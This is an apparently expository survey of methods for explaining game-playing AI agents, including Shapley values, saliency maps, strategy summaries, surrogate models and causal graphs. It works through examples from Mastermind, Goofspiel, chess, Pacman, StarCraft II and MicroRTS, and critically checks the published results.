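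A small version of Mastermind shows how the explanations change during a game. The hidden code is AA, AB, BA or BB, and the player has three guesses and loses a point for each wrong guess. The agent starts with AA. If no letter is right, the code must be BB. If one letter is in the right place, the code is AB or BA, so the agent tries BA and then, if necessary, AB. In the game that Beechey and colleagues explain, the code is AB and the agent needs all three guesses.

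They show the values as colours, but we can work out what each explanation's values must add up to. If the agent plays once against each of the four codes, it makes eight guesses: AA four times, BA twice, and AB and BB once each. Its expected return is −1 at the start, −1/2 when two codes remain and 0 when it knows the code, so the average over the eight decisions is −0.625. The totals are:

| Turn | Guess | Behaviour | Outcome | Prediction |
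|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AA | +0.5 | 0 | −0.375 |
| 2 | BA | +0.75 | +0.625 | +0.125 |
| 3 | AB | +0.875 | +0.875 | +0.625 |

On the first turn, the empty squares of the bottom row, where the first guess will go, have large positive behaviour values because they show that the game has just begun, which is when the agent guesses AA. Their prediction values are large and negative because the agent has the most guessing left to do. Every outcome value is zero because all four opening guesses have the same expected return. Beechey and colleagues describe the behaviour and prediction values on this turn as equal in size and opposite in sign. The original values can't be, because the behaviour values total 0.5 and the prediction values total −0.375, so the match probably comes from rescaling the values for display.

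On the second turn, the clue that one letter is in the right place has a large positive value for both behaviour and outcome. With the whole board hidden, the agent would repeat AA half the time and waste a guess. With only the clue visible, it chooses BA or AB, which are equally good, and regains its full expected return. But the clue's prediction value is negative, because the other possible clue would have identified the code. The prediction total is still slightly positive, so other features must outweigh the clue, presumably by showing that the first turn is over.

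On the last turn, the previous guess and its clues have high values in all three explanations. Only AB avoids another lost point, so the outcome values equal the behaviour values, as they did in Tic-Tac-Toe.

### Hiding a feature throughout the game

The 2023 paper calls its measures of return "performance". Its local measure is the outcome explanation above. Its global measure hides a feature in every situation:

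$$v_{\text{glob}}(C)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[G\;\big|\;\text{start in }s,\ \text{play }\sigma_C\text{ everywhere}\bigr].$$

The researchers calculate Shapley values for each starting situation *s* and average them over the situations the agent normally visits.

The local and global measures can give different values for the same square. In the grid with two starting squares, the row has a local value of −1/6 in the right square but a global value of 0. The global value is 0 because knowing the row adds a third of a move on average in the bottom row but saves a sixth of a move in each of the two rows above, where the row identifies the square.

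For a grid with the same best moves, Beechey and colleagues report average global values of 1.43 for the column and 0.64 for the row. Applying their definition to the grid described here gives 0.86 and 0.36. The column has the larger value in both cases, but the grids may differ or one of the calculations may be wrong, so the published values need checking before use.

Global performance resembles SGFI in hiding features for the whole game and measuring the return, but the agent stays fixed. SGFI replaces it with the best strategy for the features that remain. The two-card game shows the difference. Suppose the opponent always matches the centre card, the agent always sees its own hand, and we measure the return from the first bid:

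| Player | Return seeing everything | Return seeing only the hand | Center | Deck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best available strategy (SGFI) | 0 | −1/2 | +1/4 | +1/4 |
| Agent that matches the centre card | 0 | −1/2 | +1/4 | +1/4 |
| Agent that always opens with its 2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent that bids the opposite card | −1 | −1/2 | −1/4 | −1/4 |

The agent in the last row bids its 1 for the 2-point prize and its 2 for the 1-point prize. It would do better without seeing the prize, so the features that reveal the prize have negative performance values. SGFI can't be negative here, because the best strategy would ignore a feature that hurt it. A low or negative performance value therefore doesn't show that a feature is useless in the game, since the agent may be using it badly.

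Averaging over all the situations the agent visits would halve the values in the last three rows, since the second bid is forced and no feature affects it. In longer games, a mistake in the last round lowers the return from every earlier situation, so it is counted many times in the average. Beechey and colleagues average over all visited situations because averaging only over starting situations would give those too much weight. For a short game like Goofspiel, starting from the first round seems better, because the values then add up to the points lost per game.

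Hiding features everywhere can also lead the agent into situations it would normally never reach. If the visible values there don't match any situation from its usual play, σ<sub>*C*</sub> has nothing to average, so it doesn't define a move. Anyone using the global measure has to choose a rule for these cases and should report how often they used it.

### What each chess piece contributes to an evaluation

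Chess engines produce an evaluation as well as a move, usually in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, divides this evaluation among the pieces on the board. The method works as follows:

1. Treat every piece except the kings as a feature. The kings always stay, because an engine can't evaluate a position without them.
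2. Remove different sets of pieces and ask the engine to evaluate what is left.
3. Convert each score *x* into White's probability of winning, *p* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−0.00368*x*</sup>).
4. Calculate each piece's Shapley value from these probabilities.

A game with only the kings on the board is drawn, so the baseline is 0.5. The baseline and the values of all the pieces should add up to the evaluation of the full position. Spinnato used Stockfish 17.1, with five seconds for the original position and a tenth of a second for each of up to 10,000 altered positions per board.

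The conversion in step 3 keeps forced mates, which engines often represent with very large numbers, from dominating the results. It also gives a piece less credit when one side is already far ahead. An extra 300 centipawns, about the value of a knight, raises White's chances from 50% to 75% in a level position. If White is already 900 centipawns ahead, the same gain raises them only from 96.5% to 98.8%.

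Removing pieces can create illegal positions. If a removal leaves White's rook attacking Black's king with White to move, the program gives Black the move instead. This changes the position in a second way, since having the move can be a large advantage. If the position is still invalid, the program assigns it the default value of 0.5, even if one side has far more pieces. Like the baseline in Fujii's SSFI, this default can shift credit between pieces without changing the total. A count of how often each correction was needed would show how far to trust the values.

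In one position, a white rook on b2 contributes 0.56 to White's side and a black rook on b5 contributes 0.32 to Black's. Spinnato plausibly attributes the difference to the pawns that trap the black rook. The true handicap may be larger than this difference. Any given pawn returns to the board after the rook in half of the possible orders, so the calculation includes many positions in which the rook is less confined. The ratio between the rooks is easier to interpret than the values, because one caption in the paper describes the scale as White's winning chances minus Black's, which would double every value.

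In another position, the method finds that a white pawn on f4 helps Black. With the pawn gone, White could give checkmate in several of the altered positions. SARFA, the saliency method from the previous section, couldn't show this because its scores are never negative.

Spinnato also compared Stockfish with Leela Zero, another engine, on a position from a 2018 game between Stockfish and AlphaZero. Both rated White's position as better, but their values differed most for White's rook on f6 and Black's queen on h8. Stockfish valued the rook much more highly than the queen, while Leela valued them similarly. This could reflect a difference in how the engines evaluate positions, but differences in how they scale their centipawn scores could also contribute. The comparison covers only one position, and the paper doesn't report how much the values change when the sampling is repeated. Running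 each engine several times would be an easy first check.

These values explain why an engine rates a position highly, not why it chooses a move. If a queen raises White's winning chances by the same large amount whichever move White makes, it gives no reason to prefer one move over another. In Spinnato's example from a 2015 game between Denis Khismatullin and Pavel Eljanov, White's best move was to put the king on g1, but the method never treats the king as a feature, so it can't measure the king's contribution.

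One way to explain the choice of move more directly would be to compute Shapley values for the positions after the chosen move and after the best alternative, then subtract them piece by piece. By the linearity axiom, the differences are the Shapley values for how much better the engine rates the chosen move. Captures would need extra care because the two positions would then contain different pieces.

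The number of pieces limits what can be computed in practice. Fourteen pieces besides the kings have 16,384 subsets, which Spinnato considers about the most that is manageable, with five minutes of computing on a laptop. The thirty pieces besides the kings at the start of a game have more than a billion subsets, so 10,000 samples cover only a tiny fraction of them.

### Material, king safety and other concepts

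Players usually explain an evaluation with ideas such as king safety, which involve several pieces. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) studied 13 such concepts in Stockfish 14.1, which had both a neural network and an older, hand-coded evaluation that summed the 13 concepts.

They took 100,000 positions and measured how well linear formulas based on different sets of concepts could predict each evaluation. Their characteristic function was *r*², the share of the variation in evaluations that a formula explains. The six concepts with the highest values for the network were:

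| Concept | Neural network | Hand-written evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Winnable (adjusts for endgames that are hard to win) | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Imbalance (bonuses for certain combinations of pieces) | 0.040 | 0.076 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |
| All 13 concepts | 0.749 | 1.000 |

The last row, which isn't in the paper, totals each column as a check. By the efficiency axiom, each total should equal the *r*² of the formula with all the concepts. The hand-written evaluation is the sum of the concepts, so its total should be 1, and it is. The network's total is 0.749, but according to the paper's text, a linear combination of the concepts explains less than 50% of the variation. These figures can't both be right for the same formula and positions. Until someone resolves this, the network's column is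 safer to use as a ranking than as percentages.

King safety's value for the network is less than a quarter of its value for the hand-written evaluation. The concept is a formula that programmers wrote, and the low value shows only that this formula does little to predict the network's evaluation. Pálsson and Björnsson looked at positions where the two evaluations favoured opposite sides, and found that the hand-written one often exaggerated the danger from a rook or queen that could attack the king immediately. They concluded that the network had probably found a better way to judge the king's safety.

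The values also depend on which positions the researchers chose. If both sides had equal material in all 100,000 positions, material would explain none of the variation and have a value of zero, even if the engine's formula stayed the same. Like SVERL's prediction explanation, the study measures what helps an observer predict a number. It doesn't show how the network calculates that number or which concepts decide its moves.

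Stockfish's developers removed the hand-written evaluation in August 2023, when it was about 250 rating points weaker than the network, according to Stockfish documentation copied in a Lichess forum post, *sf wiki exploration nnue training outer flow ie chess interpretation before compression*. Spinnato's later version of Stockfish therefore has no such list of concepts to compare with the pieces.

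Pálsson and Björnsson also probed the network by training a simple model to detect a concept from the network's internal activity. The probes detected all the concepts more accurately after the network's first layer than from its input. However, in *Útskýringar fyrir Gervigreinda Leikjaspilunar Agenta*, a thesis on explaining game-playing agents, Pálsson (2024) found only a moderate correlation between how well probes detected a concept and how important it was. A network can therefore contain information about a concept even when that concept has little effect on its evaluation.

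## Summarising an agent's whole strategy

An explanation of one bid doesn't tell a player which features a program will use in the next round. To describe a whole strategy, researchers have averaged the feature values from many decisions, selected scenes for people to watch, and fitted simpler models that imitate the agent. The simplest form of averaging can't work, although averaging looks like the easiest of these methods.

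### Why the plain average is always zero

The simplest summary is each feature's average value over all the situations the agent visits. Beechey and colleagues prove that for behaviour and prediction explanations this average is zero for every feature and every agent.

The self-driving car shows why. It makes half its decisions at each of two signs. At the first, where it turns right, direction and distance each have a value of +0.25 for turning right. At the second, where it turns left, they together lower the probability of a right turn from 0.5 to 0, so each has a value of −0.25. Both features therefore average 0, even though the car needs the signs to follow its route.

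The values cancel in the same way in any game. Let *v<sub>s</sub>*(*C*) be the probability of action *a* in situation *s* when only the features in *C* are visible. Conditional hiding puts all situations with the same visible values into one group and uses the group's average. Averaging over all visited situations then means averaging the group averages, weighted by how often the agent is in each group, and that gives the overall average however we form the groups:

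$$\mathbb{E}_s\bigl[v_s(C)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}_s\Bigl[\mathbb{E}\bigl[\sigma(a\mid S)\,\big|\,S_C=s_C\bigr]\Bigr]=\mathbb{E}_s\bigl[\sigma(a\mid s)\bigr].$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on *C*, so the difference between *v<sub>s</sub>*(*C* ∪ {*i*}) and *v<sub>s</sub>*(*C*) averages to zero. A Shapley value is a weighted sum of these differences, so it also averages to zero. The same argument works for predictions if we replace the action probability with the estimated return.

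Neither marginal hiding nor Fujii's SSFI helps if the situations to explain and the alternatives come from the same pool with the same weights. Suppose one pass of the calculation explains situation *s* with alternative *s*′. An equally likely pass explains *s*′ with alternative *s* and takes the features in reverse order. Both passes compare the same two constructed situations but subtract them in the opposite order, so their results cancel.

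We therefore can't learn anything about the agent from a zero average, but we can use it to check the calculation. If the average is clearly different from zero, either the sampling error is too large or the program used one set of situations for hiding features and another for averaging.

### Averages that carry information

The proof applies to the probability of one fixed action, so other averages can differ from zero. In the car example, direction and distance have the same values as each other throughout:

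| Sign | Turning right | The turn taken | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right arrow, 10 miles | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Left arrow, 2 miles | −0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +2.5 |
| Average | 0 | +0.25 | 0 | +1.25 |
| Average absolute value | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The simplest remedy is to average the absolute values. This shows how strongly a feature influences the agent but not in which direction, and the sum across features no longer has a particular meaning. Random error can also make an unused feature look important. If the agent ignores a feature, its estimated values will scatter around zero and cancel in a plain average, but their absolute values will not cancel. If the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the unused feature gets an average absolute value of about 4 points.

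The column for the turn taken suggests a better summary. Beechey and colleagues consider averaging a feature's values over the actions in one situation, weighted by how likely the agent is to take each, and find the meaning of the result unclear. If we also average over the situations the agent visits, the meaning becomes clearer. By linearity, the result is the Shapley value for

$$V(C)=\sum_a \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\sigma(a\mid S)\mid S_C]\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

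and *V*(*C*) − *V*(∅) is the variance in the agent's action probabilities that the features in *C* account for, added up over the actions. Seeing another feature can't reduce this variance, so no feature gets a negative value. For the agent that walks clockwise around four numbered and coloured squares, the number gets 0.5 and the colour 0.25, which fits the fact that two of the squares are the same colour. An agent that always opens Goofspiel with the same card gets zeros for its opening bids, as it should. This is close to what Pálsson and Björnsson did with Stockfish's evaluations when they divided up *r*². The main drawback is that each decision counts only as often as it occurs, so a feature that matters in one rare but decisive position hardly registers.

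Beechey and colleagues suggest choosing different situations as a direction for future work. This would seem to solve that problem, but the result is easy to misread. If we give the first sign a weight of 3/4 and the second 1/4, but leave the hiding method as it was, the average value for turning right becomes +0.125. This is positive only because our sample contains more right turns than the car usually makes. If we change the hiding method to match the new weights, the average returns to zero.

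Another option is to keep the signs but group situations by the feature's value. In the two-card game, for an agent that matches the centre card, Center has a value of +0.25 for bidding the 2 whenever the 2 is up and −0.25 whenever the 1 is up, which a player can use directly. Grouping works less well for features with many values, such as Deck, which can be any of 31 sets of cards in the five-card game. It also misses features that only matter in combination. Suppose an agent bids high when it is ahead and the prize is small, or behind and the prize is large, and bids low otherwise. If the score and the prize are independent and each case is equally common, being ahead raises the probability of a high bid half the time and lowers it by the same amount the other half, so every group averages to zero.

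Outcome values don't have to cancel when averaged, because their baseline is the return of an agent that acts with a feature hidden, not an average of its normal returns. Beechey and colleagues leave open whether averaging outcome values is useful. Their grid with two starting squares shows that the average can hide where a feature helps or harms the agent. In the left square, the column is worth 4 points and the row 2. In the right square, the column is worth 1/3 and the row −1/6, and in each of the two squares above, both are worth 1/12. Weighted by visits, the averages are 5/7 for the column and 2/7 for the row. The row's negative value in the right square cancels its positive values in the two squares above, so its average comes entirely from the left square.

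These averages measure the harm from losing information in one square at a time. The global performance measure instead hides the features throughout the game, and gives 0.86 and 0.36.

### Showing people selected scenes

A strategy summary replaces the numbers with a short video of the agent playing. People can watch only a few scenes, so the method has to choose them well. Huber and colleagues used an algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which looks for moments when the agent's choice of action matters a great deal by the agent's own estimates. They scored each state by

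$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\text{second-highest}_a\,Q(s,a),$$

where *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the return the agent expects after taking action *a* in state *s*. The algorithm adds high-scoring states to the summary but skips any that look too much like one already chosen.

An earlier version subtracted the lowest *Q* instead of the second-highest. This worked in a simple version of Pacman with four actions, but the Atari version has nine, and some of them overlap. Two of the three agents in the study rarely used certain actions, so their estimates for those actions could be arbitrarily low. The new formula depends less on such estimates, but it still relies on the agent's own *Q*-values. If an agent wrongly rates two moves as equally good, the summary will tend to leave out the moment when it makes that mistake.

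Huber and colleagues tested the method with 133 people recruited online and three Pacman agents that they had trained with different rewards. One agent received the game's normal rewards, one was rewarded only for eating power pills, and one had an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost. Each participant belonged to one of four groups. Two groups saw scenes drawn at random from the agent's play, so common situations were more likely to appear, and the other two saw scenes chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. One group in each pair also saw saliency maps, drawn in green over the scenes. Every summary had five scenes, and a black bar hid the score.

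Participants had two tasks. They first described each agent's strategy and picked up to three objects that mattered most to it, such as ghosts or power pills. They then saw the agents in pairs and chose which one should play on their behalf, with a bonus for picking the one that scored more points. The researchers excluded 5 people from the first task and 11 from the second for not watching the videos properly. The average results were:

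| Summary | Score for choosing objects | Correct choice of agent |
|---|---|---|
| Random scenes | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random scenes with saliency maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| Important scenes | 2.50 | 70% |
| Important scenes with saliency maps | 2.55 | 71% |

Without saliency maps, showing people important scenes instead of random ones improved both their object scores (*p* = 0.008) and their choice of agent (*p* = 0.014). With maps, the important scenes improved object scores even more (*p* = 0.00003), but the difference in choosing agents could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.18). People who saw only random scenes did little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

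The maps added much less. The researchers report two "marginally significant" benefits. With maps, people who saw random scenes made better choices of agent (*p* = 0.062), and people who saw important scenes wrote better descriptions (*p* = 0.088). These are two results out of 17 tests, so they are weak evidence. The maps may also have done harm. Among people who saw random scenes, those with maps had about half the object score of those without. This comparison gave *p* = 0.965, but the tests appear to be one-sided tests for improvement, so a one-sided test for harm would have given about 0.035.

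The maps probably did so little for several reasons. Participants mentioned them in fewer than a third of their justifications. In a pilot study, some people thought an agent was good because its attention was spread widely, when it hadn't yet learned what to look at. The researchers' own checks also showed that the maps didn't distinguish well between certain actions. Participants with training in AI seemed to get more from the maps, but each group had only four or five of them.

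The object scores measure how well people's answers matched those that two of the researchers had chosen in advance, based on how they had trained the agents. Nobody knows which objects the agents' networks used, so these scores don't measure feature importance. Someone who said that the power-pill agent cared about power pills scored a point even if its network mostly reacted to nearby walls. The written answers better separate an agent's goals from the information it uses. People with saliency maps more often noticed that the agents attended to the area around Pacman, while people who saw important scenes more often identified what the agents were trying to achieve. Scenes thus seem to help people understand an agent's goals, and maps the information it uses, although only the first effect is well supported.

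Huber and colleagues point out that every study of single-decision explanations involves choosing scenes, even if the researchers don't treat that choice as part of the method. An earlier study they cite, of a different game, used hand-picked scenes and found a similar small benefit from saliency maps (*p* = 0.086), but a significant benefit from showing how much reward of each kind the agent expected from each action. If a good result for feature values depends on someone having picked revealing positions, it may not carry over to positions picked at random.

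### Fitting a simpler model

A fitted model, also called a surrogate, imitates the agent in a form that people can read. A decision tree, for instance, is a series of questions about the situation, with a move at the end of each branch. The copying strategy in five-card Goofspiel needs only four questions, which check in turn whether the centre card is the 5, the 4, the 3 or the 2. If it is none of these, the agent bids the 1.

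Most agents don't reduce to four questions, so a tree needs a figure for how often it agrees with the agent, known as its fidelity. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, compared the fidelity of decision trees, linear models and a method of their own. They ran trained agents for 200 episodes in each of four environments: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, a two-player version of Pong, and a small version of the strategy game MicroRTS. The models predicted the agent's actions correctly this often:

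| Environment | Features | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| LunarLander | 8 | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| PongDuel | 12 | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% |

A tree that is right 80% of the time is less faithful than it sounds, because if its errors were independent, it would predict ten moves in a row correctly only about 11% of the time. The accuracy figures should also be compared with that of the simplest possible tree, which always predicts the agent's most common action. If an agent makes the same move in three-quarters of all situations, that tree scores 75% without using any features.

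The comparison with CausalXRL also used only cases in which the researchers' causal model had found at least one cause of the agent's action. This excludes the cases where the model found no cause, so their method's advantage over the trees may be smaller in ordinary play.

Beechey and colleagues object to surrogates in general because a simple one may misrepresent the agent, while a more faithful one takes more effort to read. They argue that Shapley values avoid this trade-off by explaining the agent itself. However, as the zero average shows, Shapley values don't summarise the whole strategy, and reading thousands of separate explanations also takes considerable effort.

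Even a perfect surrogate can rely on a feature that the agent ignores. In the two-card game, suppose we fit a tree to an agent that bids the card matching the centre card. The tree can split on whether the 2 is in the centre or on whether it is in the deck, and either split predicts every bid. The fitting program will pick one, so the tree may present Deck as the only feature that matters to an agent that never looks at it. High fidelity shows only that a tree predicts the agent well in the situations used for testing. The agent may still use different features, and the tree may be wrong against an opponent who brings about unfamiliar situations.

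Reporting fidelity separately for the states that HIGHLIGHTS-DIV rates as important would make it more informative. A tree that mispredicts the agent's move mostly when two moves are nearly equal is much more useful than one that does so when the choice decides the game.

### Confidence and danger in StarCraft II

Instead of imitating an agent's moves, Sequeira and Gervasio (2023), in *IXDRL*, fitted models to measures of how the agent was doing. They call these measures "interestingness" because unusual values point to moments that a person may want to examine. Value is the agent's estimate of its future return, for example, and riskiness compares its two most probable actions. Confidence depends on how evenly the agent spreads its probability over *n* actions:

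$$\text{confidence}=1-2\left(-\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{a}\sigma(a\mid s)\log\sigma(a\mid s)\right).$$

An agent's confidence is 1 if it is certain to take one action and −1 if all actions are equally likely. Fujii's Goofspiel agent, which bid its 2 with 81% probability and its 4 with 18.9%, would have a confidence of only about 0.10 for that bid.

Sequeira and Gervasio applied this to an agent that commands a small army in the strategy game StarCraft II. The agent has to destroy an enemy command centre, and it can capture other buildings on the way to gain reinforcements, including aircraft called Banshees that the enemy can't shoot down. The researchers deliberately stopped the agent's training before it had mastered the task. Over 1,000 games, it destroyed the command centre in 36%, lost its whole army in 25% and ran out of time in the rest.

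They described each moment of these games with 529 features, such as the health of each army and the distance to the enemy. They then trained a model for each of 13 measures on about 1.3 million moments and calculated SHAP values for each model's output. Two models predicted poorly, so the researchers left them out of the analysis.

In the global analysis, which covers all the test moments together, the agent's estimate of its future return depended most on its distance from the command centre and other enemies, the health of both armies, and whether it was attacking the command centre. The researchers describe this as a ranking by mean SHAP values, but they presumably averaged absolute values, since positive and negative values should nearly cancel over a test set of this kind. Their chart avoids the cancellation by plotting a dot for every moment, coloured by the feature's value. It shows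 that the agent's estimates tend to be higher when its own army is healthy and lower when the enemy's is.

The local analysis looks at moments when a measure is far from its usual level. In one game, the agent's normally high confidence in how to use its Banshees suddenly dropped. The replay showed the aircraft turning away from the command centre as the ground units began fighting enemy infantry, and the features with the largest SHAP values reflected the same events. Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that the aircraft were "forced" to help the ground units, and suggest retraining the agent to keep its ground units out of such fights.

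This reading is plausible, but the SHAP values explain the agent only indirectly, through a model of a measure of its behaviour. Some of the 529 features also describe orders the agent has just given, so a feature such as "the Banshees are no longer attacking the command centre" may restate the agent's low confidence in using the Banshees rather than explain it. The test of the models was also easier than it could have been. The researchers split the data by moment instead of by game, so the models had usually been trained on moments just before and after the ones in the test. Testing on whole games left out of training would better show whether the models work on new games.

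The same measures can summarise play by sorting whole games into types. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks, Sequeira and Gervasio averaged each measure within each of 1,000 stretches of play and grouped the stretches with similar averages. One group contained 70 stretches in which the agent knocked out the bricks at the sides and let the ball destroy the wall from above. In another, the agent had only a few bricks left and kept failing to hit them. A person could learn a lot about the agent by watching one replay from each group. The number of groups is partly subjective, however, since the standard criterion gave 14 and the researchers chose 5.

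They didn't test any of this on users. In an earlier study, they had shown people short clips chosen using different interestingness measures. Clips from some measures conveyed the agent's abilities better than others, and using a variety of measures helped people understand what the agent could and couldn't do.

### Causal graphs in MicroRTS

Zhang and colleagues ran a small user study of CausalXRL, which gives people a graph of how the main quantities in a game affect one another. They used the full version of MicroRTS, in which each side gathers resources, builds barracks and trains several types of unit to destroy the other side. Experts chose the features, which are the numbers of each type of unit and building on each side.

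The program builds the graph from recorded games between the trained agent and a strong computer opponent:

1. For each ordered pair of features, it fits a model that predicts the next change in one feature from the current values of the other and of all the remaining features.
2. It uses the model to estimate how much that change would differ if the other feature were one standard deviation above its average instead of at its average, with everything else the same.
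3. It draws an arrow if at least 97.5% of the estimates fall on the same side of zero.

The global graph combines the estimates from all recorded situations. A local graph is made by repeating the second and third steps for a single situation, and its arrows show the size of each effect. In one position, for example, more ranged units on the agent's side predicted fewer heavy units (an effect of −0.88), and more heavy units predicted fewer ranged ones (−0.55). The researchers interpret this pair of arrows as a trade-off in what the agent builds.

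The global graph shows more than the agent's strategy. It has an arrow from the agent's barracks to its light units, but this reflects the rules of MicroRTS, in which barracks produce light units. Other arrows reflect what the opponent tends to do. To find out which arrows come from the agent's strategy, one could build a second graph from games between a different agent and the same opponent, and see which arrows change.

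The arrows also depend on the assumption that the features include everything that affects both ends of an arrow. Zhang and colleagues say the features do, but counts of units leave out where the units are. If an enemy attack near the base makes the agent build barracks and also costs it workers, the program could draw an arrow between barracks and workers even though neither affects the other. Some arrows also depend on the threshold. When the researchers raised it from a 95% to a 99% interval, three arrows disappeared from the global graph, including both arrows between heavy and ranged units. They describe the graphs as models of the agent's behaviour, not of its internal reasoning.

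Eight strategy game players, each with more than seven years of experience, took part in the study. They watched a game, wrote down the dependencies they noticed and compared them with the global graph. They then answered multiple-choice questions about what would happen next. For some questions they had a local graph, and for others they could look back through earlier positions and see SHAP values. They got 8 out of 8 right with the local graph and 4 out of 8 without it.

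The researchers call their results "exploratory and suggestive evidence" and say that the study was too small for statistical comparisons. If each player answered one question of each kind, as seems likely from the totals, four players did better with the graph and none did worse. Even if the graph made no difference, four such results would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight.

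The questions may also have favoured the graph. One asked which of the agent's units would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units, and a player can answer that by following an arrow in the graph. As with SARFA's chess puzzles, the explanation may simply have worked as a hint.

The players rated both graphs on a scale from 1 to 5. The global graph averaged 4.50 for helping them understand the agents but only 3.75 for containing enough information, and one player wanted it to show the size or direction of the effects. The local graphs averaged 4.63 and 4.38 on the same questions, and 4.75 for being consistent with the agents' strategies. These ratings are high for a method that predicted 86% of actions in the smaller version of the game. The study didn't include any incorrect graphs, so it can't show whether the players would have noticed one.

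## Testing an explanation and finding what it leaves out

People can rate an explanation highly even when it is wrong, so researchers also need to test explanations against the agent. The easiest test is to repeat the calculation with new random samples. It takes more work to change a feature in real play, to compare the explanation with positions that have a known answer, or to check whether the explanation helps someone play. Even an explanation that passes every test leaves out a lot, including how the agent combined the features and any search it did before moving.

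### Repeating the calculation

Shapley values estimated from random samples change a little each time. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the error. If we average *N* independent samples, then

$$\Pr(\text{error}>\varepsilon)\;\le\;2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2N\varepsilon^2}{w^2}\right),$$

where *w* is the distance between the smallest and largest values a sample can take.

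*Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning* (Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta, 2022) used this inequality when explaining an agent's moves in Connect Four. It calculated that about 26,500 samples are needed for each value to be within 0.01 of the truth with 99% probability. This calculation assumes that *w* is 1, but each sample is a difference between two probabilities and can range from −1 to +1, so *w* is 2. With 26,500 samples, the inequality therefore guarantees only that a value is within 0.02 of the truth with that probability, and getting within 0.01 would take about 106,000 samples. The guarantee also applies to each value separately. With 20 pieces on the board, the chance that at least one value misses the target could be as high as 20%.

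These are worst-case errors, and the real ones are usually smaller. Running the calculation ten times shows how much the values vary. If two features keep swapping ranks between runs, there is no reason to rank one above the other.

Repeating an estimate can't reveal a systematic error. For example, SSFI gives Deck a value of 1/4 for a bid by the copying strategy, even though that strategy doesn't use the deck. More samples would only confirm the 1/4, and the sum check wouldn't reveal the error either.

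### Changing a feature in real play

We can test whether the copier uses the deck by giving it two positions that differ only in the deck. Suppose it holds 1, 2 and 4 in the four-card game, the 4 is in the centre, and both players spent their 3 in the first round, so the score is level. If the first prize was the 3, the deck is {1, 2}. If it was the 2, the deck is {1, 3}. The copier bids its 4 in both positions. One pair of positions isn't enough to show that Deck never matters, but the game is small enough for a program to try every such pair.

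Often we can't change just one feature. If Center is 3 and Deck is {1, 4}, swapping the centre card for the 1 also changes Deck to {3, 4}. If the agent then bids differently, we can't tell which change caused it. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, call this a "fat-hand" intervention. They distinguish it from distortions, which alter the picture on the screen but not the game, and from changes that preserve the idea under test, such as reflecting the whole scene.

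Their paper examines how researchers use saliency maps. Of the 90 papers it reviewed, 11 used the maps to support claims about agents' behaviour, with 46 claims in all. Every claim treated the marked areas as the agent's focus, and 40 also proposed an explanation of what the agent was doing. Only 3 of the claims came with further experimental evidence. Some would be hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had mistaken a diver for an enemy.

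Atrey and colleagues recommend stating in each claim what the saliency map marks, what the agent has supposedly learned, and what the agent does as a result. They tested three claims of this kind with Toybox, a set of Atari games whose state researchers can edit. The game draws the screen from the edited state, so the agent never sees a blurred or half-erased image.

The researchers first tested a well-known claim about Breakout, that agents learn to aim the ball at a tunnel through the bricks. In one frame, the saliency map strongly marked a tunnel. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the mark should have moved with the tunnel. Instead, it weakened when the researchers shifted the bricks left and strengthened when they shifted them right. Moving the ball and paddle as well didn't restore the original pattern.

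This undermines the map as evidence of aiming, but the agent might still have been aiming. A more direct test would be to put tunnels in different places and count how often the agent sends the ball through them.

The second test used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The saliency maps often marked the displayed score as strongly as the player's own character. The researchers showed the agent false scores by resetting the score to 0 every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, fixing it for the whole game, or starting it at 3,000 and counting down. The false scores reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, usually because it died early, but the maps hardly changed. Correlations between changes in reward and changes in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant. The agent did respond to the score, as the maps suggested, but the maps did not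 show which false scores would hurt its play.

The third test examined the claim that the agent noticed enemies more as they came closer. Atrey and colleagues recorded 1,000 frames and reported no correlation between an enemy's distance and its saliency. But in their table, one of the five enemies did become more salient as it approached, with a correlation of −0.275. Another enemy has a correlation of −0.298 and a *p*-value of 0.35, which are inconsistent for 1,000 frames. A correlation of −0.030 would fit that *p*-value.

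The researchers then moved the enemies and again found no significant effect. For the enemy with the correlation of −0.275, saliency fell by 0.008 per unit of distance in ordinary play and by 0.011 when they moved it, but the second estimate had a *p*-value of 0.75. The experiment was therefore too noisy to rule out an effect as large as the one in ordinary play.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an "exploratory tool", useful for suggesting hypotheses but unreliable as explanations. The first two experiments support this well. The conclusion probably applies to Shapley values too. Beechey and colleagues also treated their explanation of the mined squares in Minesweeper as a hypothesis, although they checked it with more Shapley values rather than by changing the game.

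Other researchers have since tested saliency maps for Atari agents by obscuring parts of the picture and measuring how much the agent's output changes. Wäldchen and colleagues warn that this test can give bad explanations high scores. In their example, methods search for the smallest set of pixels that keeps an image classifier's output as "bird" when all the other pixels are random. The chosen pixels formed the outline of a bird's head that wasn't in the original photograph. These methods score very well on the test because they create a feature for the classifier to recognise. Editing the state of the game avoids this problem because the game itself draws every picture.

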